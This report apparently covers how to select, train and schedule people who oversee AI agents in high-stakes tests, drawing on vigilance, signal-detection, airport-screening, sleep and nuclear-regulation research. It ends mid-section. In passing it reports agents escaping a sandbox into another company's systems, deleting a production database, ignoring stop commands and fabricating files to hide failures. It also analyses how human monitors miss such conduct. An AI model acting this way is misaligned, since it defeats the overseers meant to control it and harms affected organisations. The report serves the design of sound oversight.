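# Selecting and training the people who oversee AI systems during high-stakes tests

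## What an overseer does during a high-stakes AI test

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, a code shell or an email account. Companies and government institutes test agents to learn what they can do and how they behave. Some of these tests are high-stakes, meaning the agent's mistakes or misconduct could harm people, property or outside computer systems. Overseers are the people who watch such a test, with a duty to notice trouble and the power to intervene. Their reliability plausibly depends on who they are, how they trained and how long they have been at the screen. Aviation and nuclear power have worked on those questions for decades, and self-driving car companies for a shorter time. Research on people who oversee AI agents is only a few years old.

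ExploitGym, for example, is an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be separate from the company's other systems and the public internet, and switches off the filters that normally block dangerous security work to measure the most the model can do. Runs can last for days. The overseer has to notice if a model assigned to break into software starts breaking into the wrong software. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of the sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

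### Approving, watching, reviewing and stopping

Approving actions one at a time gives the overseer the most control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes evaluation software called Inspect. Under the strictest setting in its guide, *Tool Approval*, the agent halts before every use of a tool, and a person approves the action, rejects it or terminates the run. The overseer needs to read a command and foresee its effects, including its part in a longer plan, since a harmless-looking step may prepare for a harmful one. The agent waits for each decision, so the strain comes from the number of decisions rather than their speed. UK AISI acknowledges that approving everything "can be quite tedious" and shows how to send only shell and Python commands to a person while file reads pass automatically. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell,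 Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how too many requests lead to approval fatigue, in which overseers drift towards accepting requests without reading them.

Approving a request may also not let an overseer review every action that follows from it. In one configuration that UK AISI documents, the agent submits a whole script as a single request, and no approval policy reviews the calls the script then makes to tools on the host machine. The overseer therefore has to be able to read the script and understand what it will do before approving it.

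Watching a live run is a different job because the agent does not wait for the overseer. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves outputs, from a human "on the loop", who monitors and can intervene. The person on the loop needs steady attention and a good sense of normal activity, and may have only seconds to react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents involving deployed AI systems. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, so a person watching the log might have understood what was happening and still been too late to stop it.

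An overseer who reviews records afterwards has hours or days to do it, and benefits from an investigator's habits of reconstructing the sequence of events, comparing the agent's summary with the raw log, and asking what is missing. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) notes that "human oversight" usually means supervision while the system runs, and treats inspection in hindsight as a separate stage. In a test that lasts several days the two overlap, because someone who reads Monday's records on Tuesday morning can still protect Tuesday's run. Some problems are visible only in this kind of review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that certain warning signs emerge only across many outputs, over days or weeks, and assigns the work of finding them to a separate layer of oversight with its own staff.

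Stopping the test takes the least technical skill and perhaps the most nerve. The overseer has to act on incomplete evidence, knowing that a false alarm wastes an expensive run. They therefore need stop authority, the recognised power to halt a test at once without asking permission or facing a penalty. They also need to know exactly what each control does. In Inspect, "terminate" ends the current sample (one attempt at one test problem), but other attempts may continue. Wang and colleagues also record an agent that began mass-deleting a user's email and continued despite repeated stop commands. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule helps a hesitant overseer by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but 30 minutes may be too long if an agent acts within seconds.

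One person does not have to do all four tasks. Ditz and colleagues distinguish domain experts, who can judge whether an output is sound, from people who are trained to spot AI failures but are not experts in the task. A security test could use a specialist to approve commands and a generalist to watch for an agent leaving its permitted area.

### Older jobs of the same kind

An overseer in a high-stakes AI test is in much the same position as a pilot watching an autopilot, an operator in a reactor control room or a safety driver (the person in a self-driving test car who must take over when the system fails). The machine does most of the work and does it well. Failures are rare, so the person has little to do between them, but when one occurs the person must understand it quickly and act. This report draws on those older fields because of these similarities, though the differences mostly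 make the overseer's job harder.

AI agents work faster than people can read. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects, the instructions it gives them, and its changes of plan. An aircraft also produces more data than anyone could read, but designers have had decades to reduce it to a few instruments. Nobody has yet settled what the equivalent instruments for an agent would be.

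A safety driver watches one car, but an AI test can have many agents running at once. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the July 2026 test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. METR's investigators had so much text to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

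The agent's work may also exceed the overseer's expertise. A captain can fly the aircraft by hand, but the overseer of a security test may be unable to find the software flaw that the agent has just found. The overseer may therefore struggle to tell whether the agent's next command is a clever step towards the goal or a breach of the rules.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures from users by fabricating files or presenting unsupported results. Older automation can also mask a fault, as when a controller keeps correcting for a developing problem and holds the readings steady until the problem is beyond control. Unlike a failing autopilot, however, a failing agent can write a fluent account of its own success, and an overseer who relies on that account has lost an independent source of evidence.

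The AI test is easier in one respect, because an overseer can usually shut off an agent in a sandbox, while an aircraft can't simply be shut off in flight. Some work is lost, but the overseer rarely has to finish the agent's task by hand. This advantage shrinks once the agent has acted on outside systems, because halting it does not undo what it has already done there.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

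*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about factories and process plants, is the classic account of why people do such jobs badly. Designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to watching, and that this arrangement gradually makes them less able to take over.

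Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The fall in detection as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement, and too little checking of a machine that has rarely failed is called automation complacency. An automatic alarm can help, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

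Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After long enough spent only monitoring, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. Operators also become worse at recalling how the plant behaves, because people retrieve best what they use often. And someone who has only been watching lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need better than average skill just when theirs may have faded.

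The last step in Bainbridge's argument bears most directly on AI. If a computer makes decisions because human judgement is inadequate for them, the human monitor has no sound basis for deciding which to accept. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task". She expected the monitor to judge, at most, whether the decisions looked acceptable overall.

She suggested keeping people in the control room and giving them a period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. She also suggested training them in general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She thought the machine should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. She expected the most successful systems, which almost never need a person to step in, to require the greatest investment in training.

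Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. It also states its half-hour limit too firmly for a single figure covering all monitoring jobs. Its argument has still lasted well. About thirty years later, a review with nearly the same title, *The ironies of automation*, revisited it with case studies from three domains and found that technology was faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Mitchell and colleagues now extend the argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence comes largely from people who use AI for their own work and check it as they go. An overseer with no stake in the agent's output is in a somewhat different position, so the extension is plausible but not established. In tests, losing hand skill probably matters less than it did in the plants Bainbridge described, and losing diagnostic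 skill matters at least as much. A security specialist who spends a year approving an agent's commands and writing none may get worse at seeing what is wrong with them.

### A chain with three links

It helps to break a successful intervention into parts. The overseer must be attending when the evidence appears, must recognise it as a problem, and must act before the harm is done. In symbols, where the upright bar means "given that":

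P(success) = P(attend) × P(recognise | attend) × P(act in time | attend and recognise)

Three links are enough to show where a remedy acts, though more detailed versions of the chain exist. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant cues are available, whether the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly, and whether the overseer can intervene by some workable means. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a method for estimating how likely reactor staff are to make an error, divides each human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams.

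In a purely hypothetical example, an overseer might pay attention 90% of the time, recognise 60% of the problems that appear during that time, and act soon enough on 70% of those. The chance of a successful intervention would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38%, even though none of the three rates looks disastrous alone. Perfect attention would raise it only to 42%, while raising recognition from 60% to 80% would bring it to about 50%.

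Suppose the organisation makes the agent wait for approval before each action. The overseer is then almost certain to act in time, so the third figure rises to 100% and the product to 54%. But if the large number of requests reduces attention to 50%, the product falls to 30%, which is lower than before the change.

If an agent takes five harmful actions and the overseer has a separate 38% chance of catching each, the overseer has about a 91% chance of catching at least one, which is enough if one catch ends the test. If every action does damage, the overseer has to catch all five, and the chance of that is less than 1%. Both figures assume that the misses are independent, and they often will not be. An overseer who does not understand a trick will miss it every time, so if the agent uses the same trick for all five actions, the chance of catching any of them stays at 38%.

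Published cases show that the links can fail separately. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. They were paying attention, since they ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence barely changed between tasks, even though detection varied a great deal. Wang and colleagues coded 152 of their 695 incidents as failures that went undetected, 60 as visible failures with no real opportunity to stop them, and 42 as failed attempts to stop the system or hand control back to a person. An incident could belong to more than one category. The undetected failures include lapses of both attention and recognition, and incident reports seldom show which occurred.

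Selection can improve attention and recognition, by finding people who stay attentive and people who know the subject. Training mainly improves recognition, but it also helps people act if it includes practice at stopping a run. Rotation, the planned movement of people off the monitoring task, protects attention. Rest does too, and a tired person is also likely to be slower to understand and to act. None of these measures can solve engineering problems such as a log that omits the evidence, a stop control that does not work, or a nine-second deletion that is too fast for a person to stop.

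The chain also leaves out false alarms, so an overseer who halted every test in its first minute would score perfectly on it, even though no test would finish.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Experiments can show that one thing causes another, for example that longer watches lower the detection rate, because the researcher varies the length of the watch and keeps everything else the same. But the conditions are not very realistic. Sessions are short, the volunteers are often students, and failures come far more often than in a real test because researchers need enough of them to measure detection.

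Validity studies follow people from hiring into the job and measure how closely a test score tracks later performance. They can show which applicants are likely to do better, but not whether training would improve anyone's performance. A test that predicts success in one job may not predict it in another.

Programme records, such as licensing rules and company procedures, show that an organisation found an arrangement workable and kept to it for years. They seldom show that the arrangement kept people safe, because there is usually no comparison group. For example, a regulator that requires every operator to requalify cannot compare them with operators who did not.

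Accident reports describe in the most detail how several small failures combine, often minute by minute. They can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody investigates the shifts on which the overseer noticed the problem in time. Collections of AI incidents have the same gap. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the relative sizes of their categories because their sources record only what became public. Bainbridge made a similar complaint in 1983 about data on designers' mistakes, noting that people report some types of error more readily than others.

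## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare failures

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention goes back to experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948. The Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators became less reliable as a watch went on, and asked Mackworth to study the problem. In his experiments, a volunteer sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one each second. Twelve times in each half-hour the pointer jumped a double step, and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. The National Academies describe the same pattern, with accuracy falling about 10 percent after 30 minutes and more gradually after that.

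Misses rose from 16% to 28%. Most of the rise came early, so replacing the volunteers after an hour would have been too late to prevent it. Even fresh volunteers missed about one jump in six, and no rotation schedule could have removed those misses.

According to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in detection. Urging volunteers to be especially attentive had no effect.

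### Lost sensitivity and a stricter criterion

The detection rate alone does not show why people miss more as time passes. Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. It assumes that every event gives the overseer some amount of evidence of trouble. Harmful events usually give more than harmless ones, but the amounts overlap, so some harmless commands look worse than some harmful ones. The overseer says "trouble" whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average harmful event and the average harmless one, in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from the hit rate H, which is the share of harmful events the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of harmless events the overseer flags:

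d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −2 for 2.3%. The criterion's height above the average harmless event is −z(F), so someone who flags fewer harmless events has a stricter criterion.

Two imaginary overseers, Anna and Ben, each start a watch catching 84% of harmful actions and wrongly flagging 2.3% of harmless ones. Two hours later, each catches only 69% of harmful actions.

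| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at the start | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Anna, two hours later | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Ben, two hours later | 69% | 2.3% | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Anna can tell harmful actions from harmless ones as well as before, but she now wants more evidence before she speaks up. Her manager could assure her that a needless pause does little harm and that nobody will blame her for one. If her criterion returns to 2.0, she will catch 84% of harmful actions again. The same advice would be bad for Ben, because he would have to lower his criterion to 1.5 to get back to 84%, and he would then flag 67 in every thousand harmless actions instead of 23. He needs a rest, a clearer display or more training in recognizing harmful actions.

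The false-alarm rate distinguishes the two only if there are enough false alarms to count. Over 100 harmless actions, Ben would raise about two false alarms and Anna one or none, a difference that could easily be chance. Most vigilance experiments have this problem, which has helped prolong a 60-year dispute. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues later argued that many apparent losses of sensitivity are really changes of criterion. If people already raise almost no false alarms, a stricter criterion can lower only the hit rate, and the formula then gives a smaller d′.

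Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot words for four-legged creatures. Some volunteers saw these words only among common objects, which hardly anyone would flag by mistake. Others also saw words for creatures without four legs, which people did flag by mistake. When the analysis compared only the two kinds of creatures, volunteers' criterion still became stricter over time, but their sensitivity no longer fell. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts are real but think it goes too far to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

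Someone who has stopped looking produces much the same figures, because people who are daydreaming flag nothing, so their hits and false alarms both fall. Klein and Feltmate report that when researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for such lapses, they found evidence for lapses rather than lost sensitivity. Neither reassurance nor training would help much with a lapse, but having someone else take over might.

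Organisations that test AI systems should record their overseers' false alarms as well as their misses. Researchers often neglect this. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the field, criticises studies for relying too heavily on hit rates, accuracy and simple reaction times.

The formula also assumes that harmful and harmless events vary equally around their averages. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) discusses evidence against this assumption in baggage screening and examines an alternative measure, da, that allows harmful items to vary more. Harmful actions by an AI agent probably also vary more than routine ones, so the formula is best treated as a first approximation.

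### What makes the decline steeper

Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist who worked on both vigilance and automation, found that memory demands and pace mattered in combination. In one of his 1970s experiments, some volunteers did a "simultaneous" task, in which they listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise and the burst contained everything they needed. Others did a "successive" task, in which they heard a series of tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing each tone with a remembered standard. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute over three 15-minute blocks. Hits and false alarms fell in every group, but sensitivity fell only among people who did the successive task at the faster pace.

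See and colleagues (1995) later pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity much more widely. The drop in sensitivity from the first period of a watch to the last, divided by a measure of the ordinary variation in scores, averaged 0.71. In successive tasks with simple sights or sounds, the average was 0.38 when events came slowly and 0.72 when they came quickly. These studies predate Thomson's criticism, so some of the loss may be an artefact of low false-alarm rates.

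An overseer who reads an agent's log is usually doing a successive task with symbols, because they have to compare each command with what they remember about what the agent may do. Only eight of the 138 conditions were of this type. Their average loss of sensitivity was 0.78 at slow rates and 0.76 at fast ones, so slowing the log down might not help, though eight conditions are too few to be confident. An easier remedy is to display the list of permitted systems next to each command, so that the overseer can compare the two on the screen and has less to remember.

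### Exhausted resources or too little stimulation

According to resource theory, sustained attention uses up a limited mental supply. According to underload theory, monotonous work gives people too little stimulation, so their minds wander. If an overseer is starting to miss things, resource theory implies reducing their work, while underload theory implies making it more varied.

The best evidence for resource theory is that the decline tends to be steeper when events come faster. A faster stream is more stimulating, so underload theory seems to predict a shallower decline. People also tend to finish these tasks more distressed and less engaged than when they started, and they report that the work took effort, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that watching is merely dull.

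The effect of Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain with resource theory, because answering a telephone provides very little rest. In another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Thirty seconds seems long enough to break up the monotony but short for restoring depleted resources.

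Some newer theories combine the two. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* describes resource-control theory, in which people become less able to keep their attention on the task but can still perceive the signal. This can explain why people find the work tiring and also notice their minds wandering. Dynamic-allocation resource theory instead explains the decline as a way of saving effort, in which people speed up and change how readily they report trouble before they are exhausted.

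Expectations may also affect performance. Volunteers often begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get, and become more reluctant to respond as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this idea. An overseer who trains on exercises full of failures and then watches a quiet test could become more reluctant to respond for the same reason.

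Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain all the results, and this seems right given how badly each theory fits some of them. Moving someone to different work both relieves monotony and interrupts the demand on attention, so the case for rotation does not depend on which theory is correct. The theories matter more when deciding whether to give a bored overseer a second job to do while watching. This seems sensible under underload theory, but experiments on automation suggest it is dangerous.

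### Watching a machine that usually works

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used a flight simulation to study people who, unlike Mackworth's volunteers, had a machine helping them watch for faults. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they also had to notice any fault it failed to correct. The share of faults the system corrected stayed constant for some volunteers, while for others it alternated every ten minutes between about 88% and about 56%.

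Volunteers caught about 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. A busy person has little reason to keep checking a machine that behaves steadily. The researchers called this automation-induced complacency and wrote that their results were the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance.

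The researchers also ran the test with monitoring as the volunteers' only task. The volunteers then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do. This is a good reason not to let an overseer write up results or answer messages during a live run. Even without other work, monitoring can get worse over time, as it did when Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave people a 30-minute monitoring task.

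Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) then tried briefly returning the work to the person. Volunteers did a similar simulation in three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over. All the groups had noticed failures poorly during the first 40 minutes of automation. After the manual period, both of these groups caught significantly more failures than before, which fits Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should have some hands-on control in every shift.

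The manual period may have worked because it reminded volunteers what an engine fault looks like, or because it broke up the session, as Mackworth's telephone call did. The reason matters for AI tests because an overseer often cannot do the agent's job by hand. The nearest equivalent would be working through part of the raw log without the agent's summary, which should help if the benefit comes from practice at diagnosis. If it comes from the change of activity, a short walk might work as well.

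### When trouble is rare

Mackworth's pointer gave a signal every two and a half minutes on average, but serious misconduct by an agent under test may be much rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search simulated X-ray images of baggage for a target object. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did, although the images were no harder to search.

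Most of this effect seems to come from the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. When Wolfe and Van Wert later put targets in 98% of the bags, people became too ready to report one and false alarms rose. People also answered "nothing here" more quickly when targets were rare. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprints the study's abstract in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*.

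A stricter criterion is a reasonable response to rarity if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and one of them is harmful. Anna, at the start of her watch, would raise about 230 false alarms and have an 84% chance of catching the harmful action. If she only wanted to be right as often as possible, she would do better to approve everything and be wrong once. In a high-stakes test, she needs to accept many false alarms to avoid a miss, because the one miss may do far more harm than all the false alarms. But day to day, she will find that almost every alarm is a waste of time.

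Rare threats are also harder to catch in live monitoring. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes an experiment with simulated surveillance cameras. People who were shown two threats in two hours failed to detect them correctly about 45% of the time, and the error rate fell to 25% when threats were more frequent.

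Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, questioned how much of the tendency to miss rare targets would remain outside the laboratory. When volunteers could correct the response they had just made, the misses largely went away. Some of the original misses may therefore have come from people pressing "no" by habit and realising their mistake too late. An airport screener can call a bag back, but an overseer who has just approved a deletion may not be able to undo it. A delay of a few seconds between approval and execution, with a button to cancel, would give the overseer that chance.

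Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, varied how often targets appeared in a simulated test for working airport screeners and found that this also shifted the screeners' criterion for reporting a target. Job experience evidently does not remove the effect, although a shifted criterion is easier to correct than an inability to see the threat.

### The 20-minute rule for airport screeners

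Airport screening is an unusual case in which a rotation rule can be compared with data from the people who work under it. Under the European Commission (2023) rules, cabin-baggage screeners "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then stay away from the images for at least 10 minutes. They need not rest during this time, and they often do another job at the checkpoint. The rule applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Cargo screeners have the same limit. Two recent amendments, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), make many changes to aviation security but do not change the 20-minute limit.

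The evidence for the number is thin. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) write that it does not come from research on X-ray images. They believe it comes from general vigilance research like Mackworth's, citing a conversation with an airport security expert.

Experiments with simulated screening offer little support for the limit. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger had one group of professionals work for 60 minutes without a break, while another took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes. Performance did not fall in either group, though the people who took breaks reported less distress. Chavaillaz and colleagues compared three break schedules for novices over an hour and found no difference in performance. In a longer study by Ghylin and colleagues, screeners worked four one-hour blocks. Their hits, false alarms and response times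 were all lower after the first hour, which looks more like Anna's problem than Ben's.

Data from working airports show that how well screeners sustain their performance depends on how fast the images come. Screening systems insert pictures of fictional threats into some of the images and record how many the staff catch. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used such records to study sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate held steady when images came slowly, but when screeners analysed more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The miss rate thus more than doubled over the half-hour, and most of the increase came after 20 minutes, when the European rule would have moved the screener to another job.

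Buser and colleagues then persuaded a national aviation authority to let 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to the usual rotation. The study ran for 18 weeks and covered 436,512 images. In the long sessions, detection stayed stable at low and average workloads, but at high workloads screeners spent less time on each image as time went on and caught fewer threats. The researchers suggest that regulators consider a limit of 30 or 40 minutes.

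That suggestion is reasonable for a quiet checkpoint, but the study does not show that screeners can safely work a compulsory hour. Screeners in the study could stop whenever they felt tired or unable to concentrate, so those still working after 50 minutes had chosen to continue. Sessions averaged only about 35 minutes. The inserted threats probably helped keep performance up, because they made targets less rare and screeners learned at once whether they had caught them. Mackworth had already found that feedback could prevent the decline. An overseer in an AI test who gets no immediate feedback might not sustain their performance for as long.

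The European rule rightly takes the flow of images into account, but it distinguishes only between interrupted and uninterrupted flow. The airport data suggest a sliding limit, with shorter turns when the work comes quickly. Performance also seems to depend on more than time on task. In the 60-minute group, differences between individual screeners accounted for 9.9% of the variation in hits, while time on task, workload, time of day and the date together accounted for 1.8%. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser's (2023) doctoral thesis, also reports marked differences in how long people chose to work and how long they would have liked to. A single limit will therefore be too long for some people and needlessly short for others.

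### Volunteers at a clock and experts at a log

Experts' performance does not always decline with time on task. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) found that screening performance mostly improved. Its explanation is that a tumour stays on the image for as long as the expert wants to look, whereas a double jump of Mackworth's pointer lasted only an instant. Mammograms are also more varied than a clock face, and the experts may have cared more about finding cancers than volunteers do about finding jumps.

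Approving an agent's commands and reading its records afterwards resemble reading mammograms, because the evidence stays available until the overseer examines it. Watching a live run is closer to Mackworth's task, because the overseer has only a short time to act. Neither result justifies a single time limit for all of an overseer's duties.

The volunteers in these experiments were also shown what to look for before they began, whether it was the double jump, the louder tone or the engine fault. An overseer may have to recognise a kind of misconduct that nobody has described. Vigilance experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about the attention step in the chain set out earlier, but much less about the recognition step. Expert knowledge should help with recognition, but a security specialist's confidence in that knowledge could also make them more likely to approve a familiar-looking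 command without checking it. The experiments above can't show which effect is larger.

Measuring sensitivity properly can also make a task less realistic, because it requires many false alarms. Some researchers have therefore urged their colleagues to design tasks that provoke more of them. Harry Jerison, an early vigilance researcher, objected that people on a real watch make very few false alarms, and that provoking them might remove the thing worth studying.

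These experiments differ most from AI tests in length. Mackworth's volunteers watched for two hours and most later volunteers for less, while some AI tests run for days. Researchers cannot use an afternoon session with a rested volunteer to predict how the same person will perform at four in the morning on the third night of a test, after two nights of lost sleep.

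## Studies of sleep loss and long shifts, and the hour limits built on them

Sleep researchers have studied people in roughly that state. Fatigue here means impairment from lost sleep, time awake, time of day or long hours of work. A telephone call could revive Mackworth's volunteers when they were bored on a quiet watch, but someone who has missed two nights of sleep needs to sleep.

### Long days and short nights

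In 1997 Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid published a comparison of the effects of staying awake and drinking alcohol. Forty volunteers stayed awake for 28 hours on one occasion, and on another drank alcohol every half-hour until their blood alcohol reached about 0.10%. Both times they took a computer test of hand-eye coordination every half-hour. Their scores fell by an average of 0.74% an hour between the tenth and 26th hours awake, and by 1.16% for each 0.01% of blood alcohol. After 17 hours awake, scores had therefore fallen by about 5.2% (7 hours × 0.74%), the same drop as at a blood alcohol level of just under 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. After 24 hours the equivalent was roughly 0.10%.

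The comparison is limited because the volunteers reached their 17th hour awake in the middle of the night, when people perform badly anyway, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time awake from that of time of day. Steering a cursor is also very different from judging whether a command is safe.

Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) studied the effects of sleeping too little for many nights in a row, which is more common than missing a whole night. They assigned 48 healthy adults to eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks, or to three days without sleep. The main test measured how quickly people pressed a button when a signal appeared, and counted responses slower than half a second as lapses. People who had eight hours in bed changed little. In the other groups, lapses increased day after day. By the end of the two weeks, people who had six hours in bed did about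 as badly as someone who had missed one night of sleep, and those who had four hours did about as badly as someone who had missed two.

Lapses rose almost in proportion to the total hours people had spent awake beyond about 16 a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night exceeds that limit by two hours a day, or about 28 hours in two weeks. Many people on a demanding project would call six hours of sleep normal.

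The volunteers did not notice how far their performance had declined. Their sleepiness ratings rose in the first few days and then nearly levelled off, while their lapses kept increasing. At the end, when they were performing worst, they reported feeling only slightly sleepy. The ratings also did not differ clearly between the people who had six hours in bed and those who had four.

A rule that lets people work until they say they are tired may identify the overseer who has just had one terrible night, but it is likely to miss the one who has slept badly for ten days and now feels normal. An overseer who reports being too tired should come off the watch without an argument. "I'm fine" is weak evidence of fitness, so a manager needs to check it against a record of hours worked and slept.

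### Nights, long shifts and time since a break

In a 2003 review, Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker pooled accident and injury data from industrial workplaces, using studies in which the hazards seemed to be about the same on every shift. Compared with the morning shift, risk was about 18% higher in the afternoon and 30% higher at night. In a run of night shifts, risk was about 6% higher on the second night than on the first, 17% higher on the third and 36% higher on the fourth. Risk in the twelfth hour of a shift was more than double the average for the first eight hours.

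In the same year, Tucker, Folkard and Ian Macdonald studied breaks using injury records from a car plant where people worked for two hours at a time. Injury risk rose steadily after each break, and it was about twice as high in the last half-hour before the next break as in the first half-hour. The pattern was much the same by day and by night. A short break therefore seems to help even when the worker is short of sleep, though it does not replace the sleep.

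These are observational data, and night shifts may also have fewer supervisors or less experienced staff than day shifts. The outcome was usually a physical injury, and nobody knows whether missed lines in a log follow the same pattern. Still, the direction of the effect agrees with the laboratory work, and running an AI test through a fourth consecutive night with the same crew creates a risk that a different rota could avoid.

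Naps can reverse some of the effects of sleep loss. NASA researchers led by Mark Rosekind tested planned naps on scheduled trans-Pacific flights in a study published in 1994. Twelve pilots had 40-minute opportunities to sleep in their seats during the cruise while the rest of the crew flew, and nine others had none. The pilots who were allowed to nap fell asleep on 93% of their opportunities, for about 26 minutes on average. In the last 90 minutes of flight, recordings of brain activity and eye movements showed 120 brief episodes of sleepiness among the nine pilots without naps and 34 among the twelve with them. The sample was small, but these were working pilots on real flights. Pilots had 20 minutes after the nap period to wake up fully before resuming duty, and a test team would need to allow the same. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not authorised planned naps in the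 cockpit seat, although regulators in several other countries have.

### The nuclear limits

US nuclear plants have some of the most detailed hour limits for people who watch automated systems. The limits are in section 26.205 of the federal energy regulations and cover operators, maintenance workers, security officers and some others. According to the July 2026 text in eCFR's *Work hours*, these workers may not work more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period, 26 hours in any 48-hour period or 72 hours in any seven days. They must have a 10-hour break between shifts, which can be cut to eight hours when a crew changes schedule, and a 34-hour break in any nine days.

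Those limits control the worst days and weeks. The plant must also control fatigue that builds up over months, in one of two ways. It can guarantee a minimum number of days off, which for an operator on 12-hour shifts is an average of 2.5 a week. Or it can hold everyone to an average of 54 hours a week over up to six weeks.

The daily limit is generous, since an operator who gets up 90 minutes before a 16-hour shift will have been awake for more than 17 hours when it ends. Dawson and Reid compared 17 hours awake to a 0.05% blood alcohol level. The 26-hour limit does prevent two such days in a row. The limits are the same for day and night work, so a plant may schedule the 16 hours at either time.

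When companies count hours toward the limits, they may leave out breaks within a shift only if workers have a reasonable opportunity and a suitable place to sleep. They may also leave out shift turnover, the time one crew spends briefing the next, so the limits give crews no reason to hurry the briefing.

### Waivers, self-declaration and fatigue assessments

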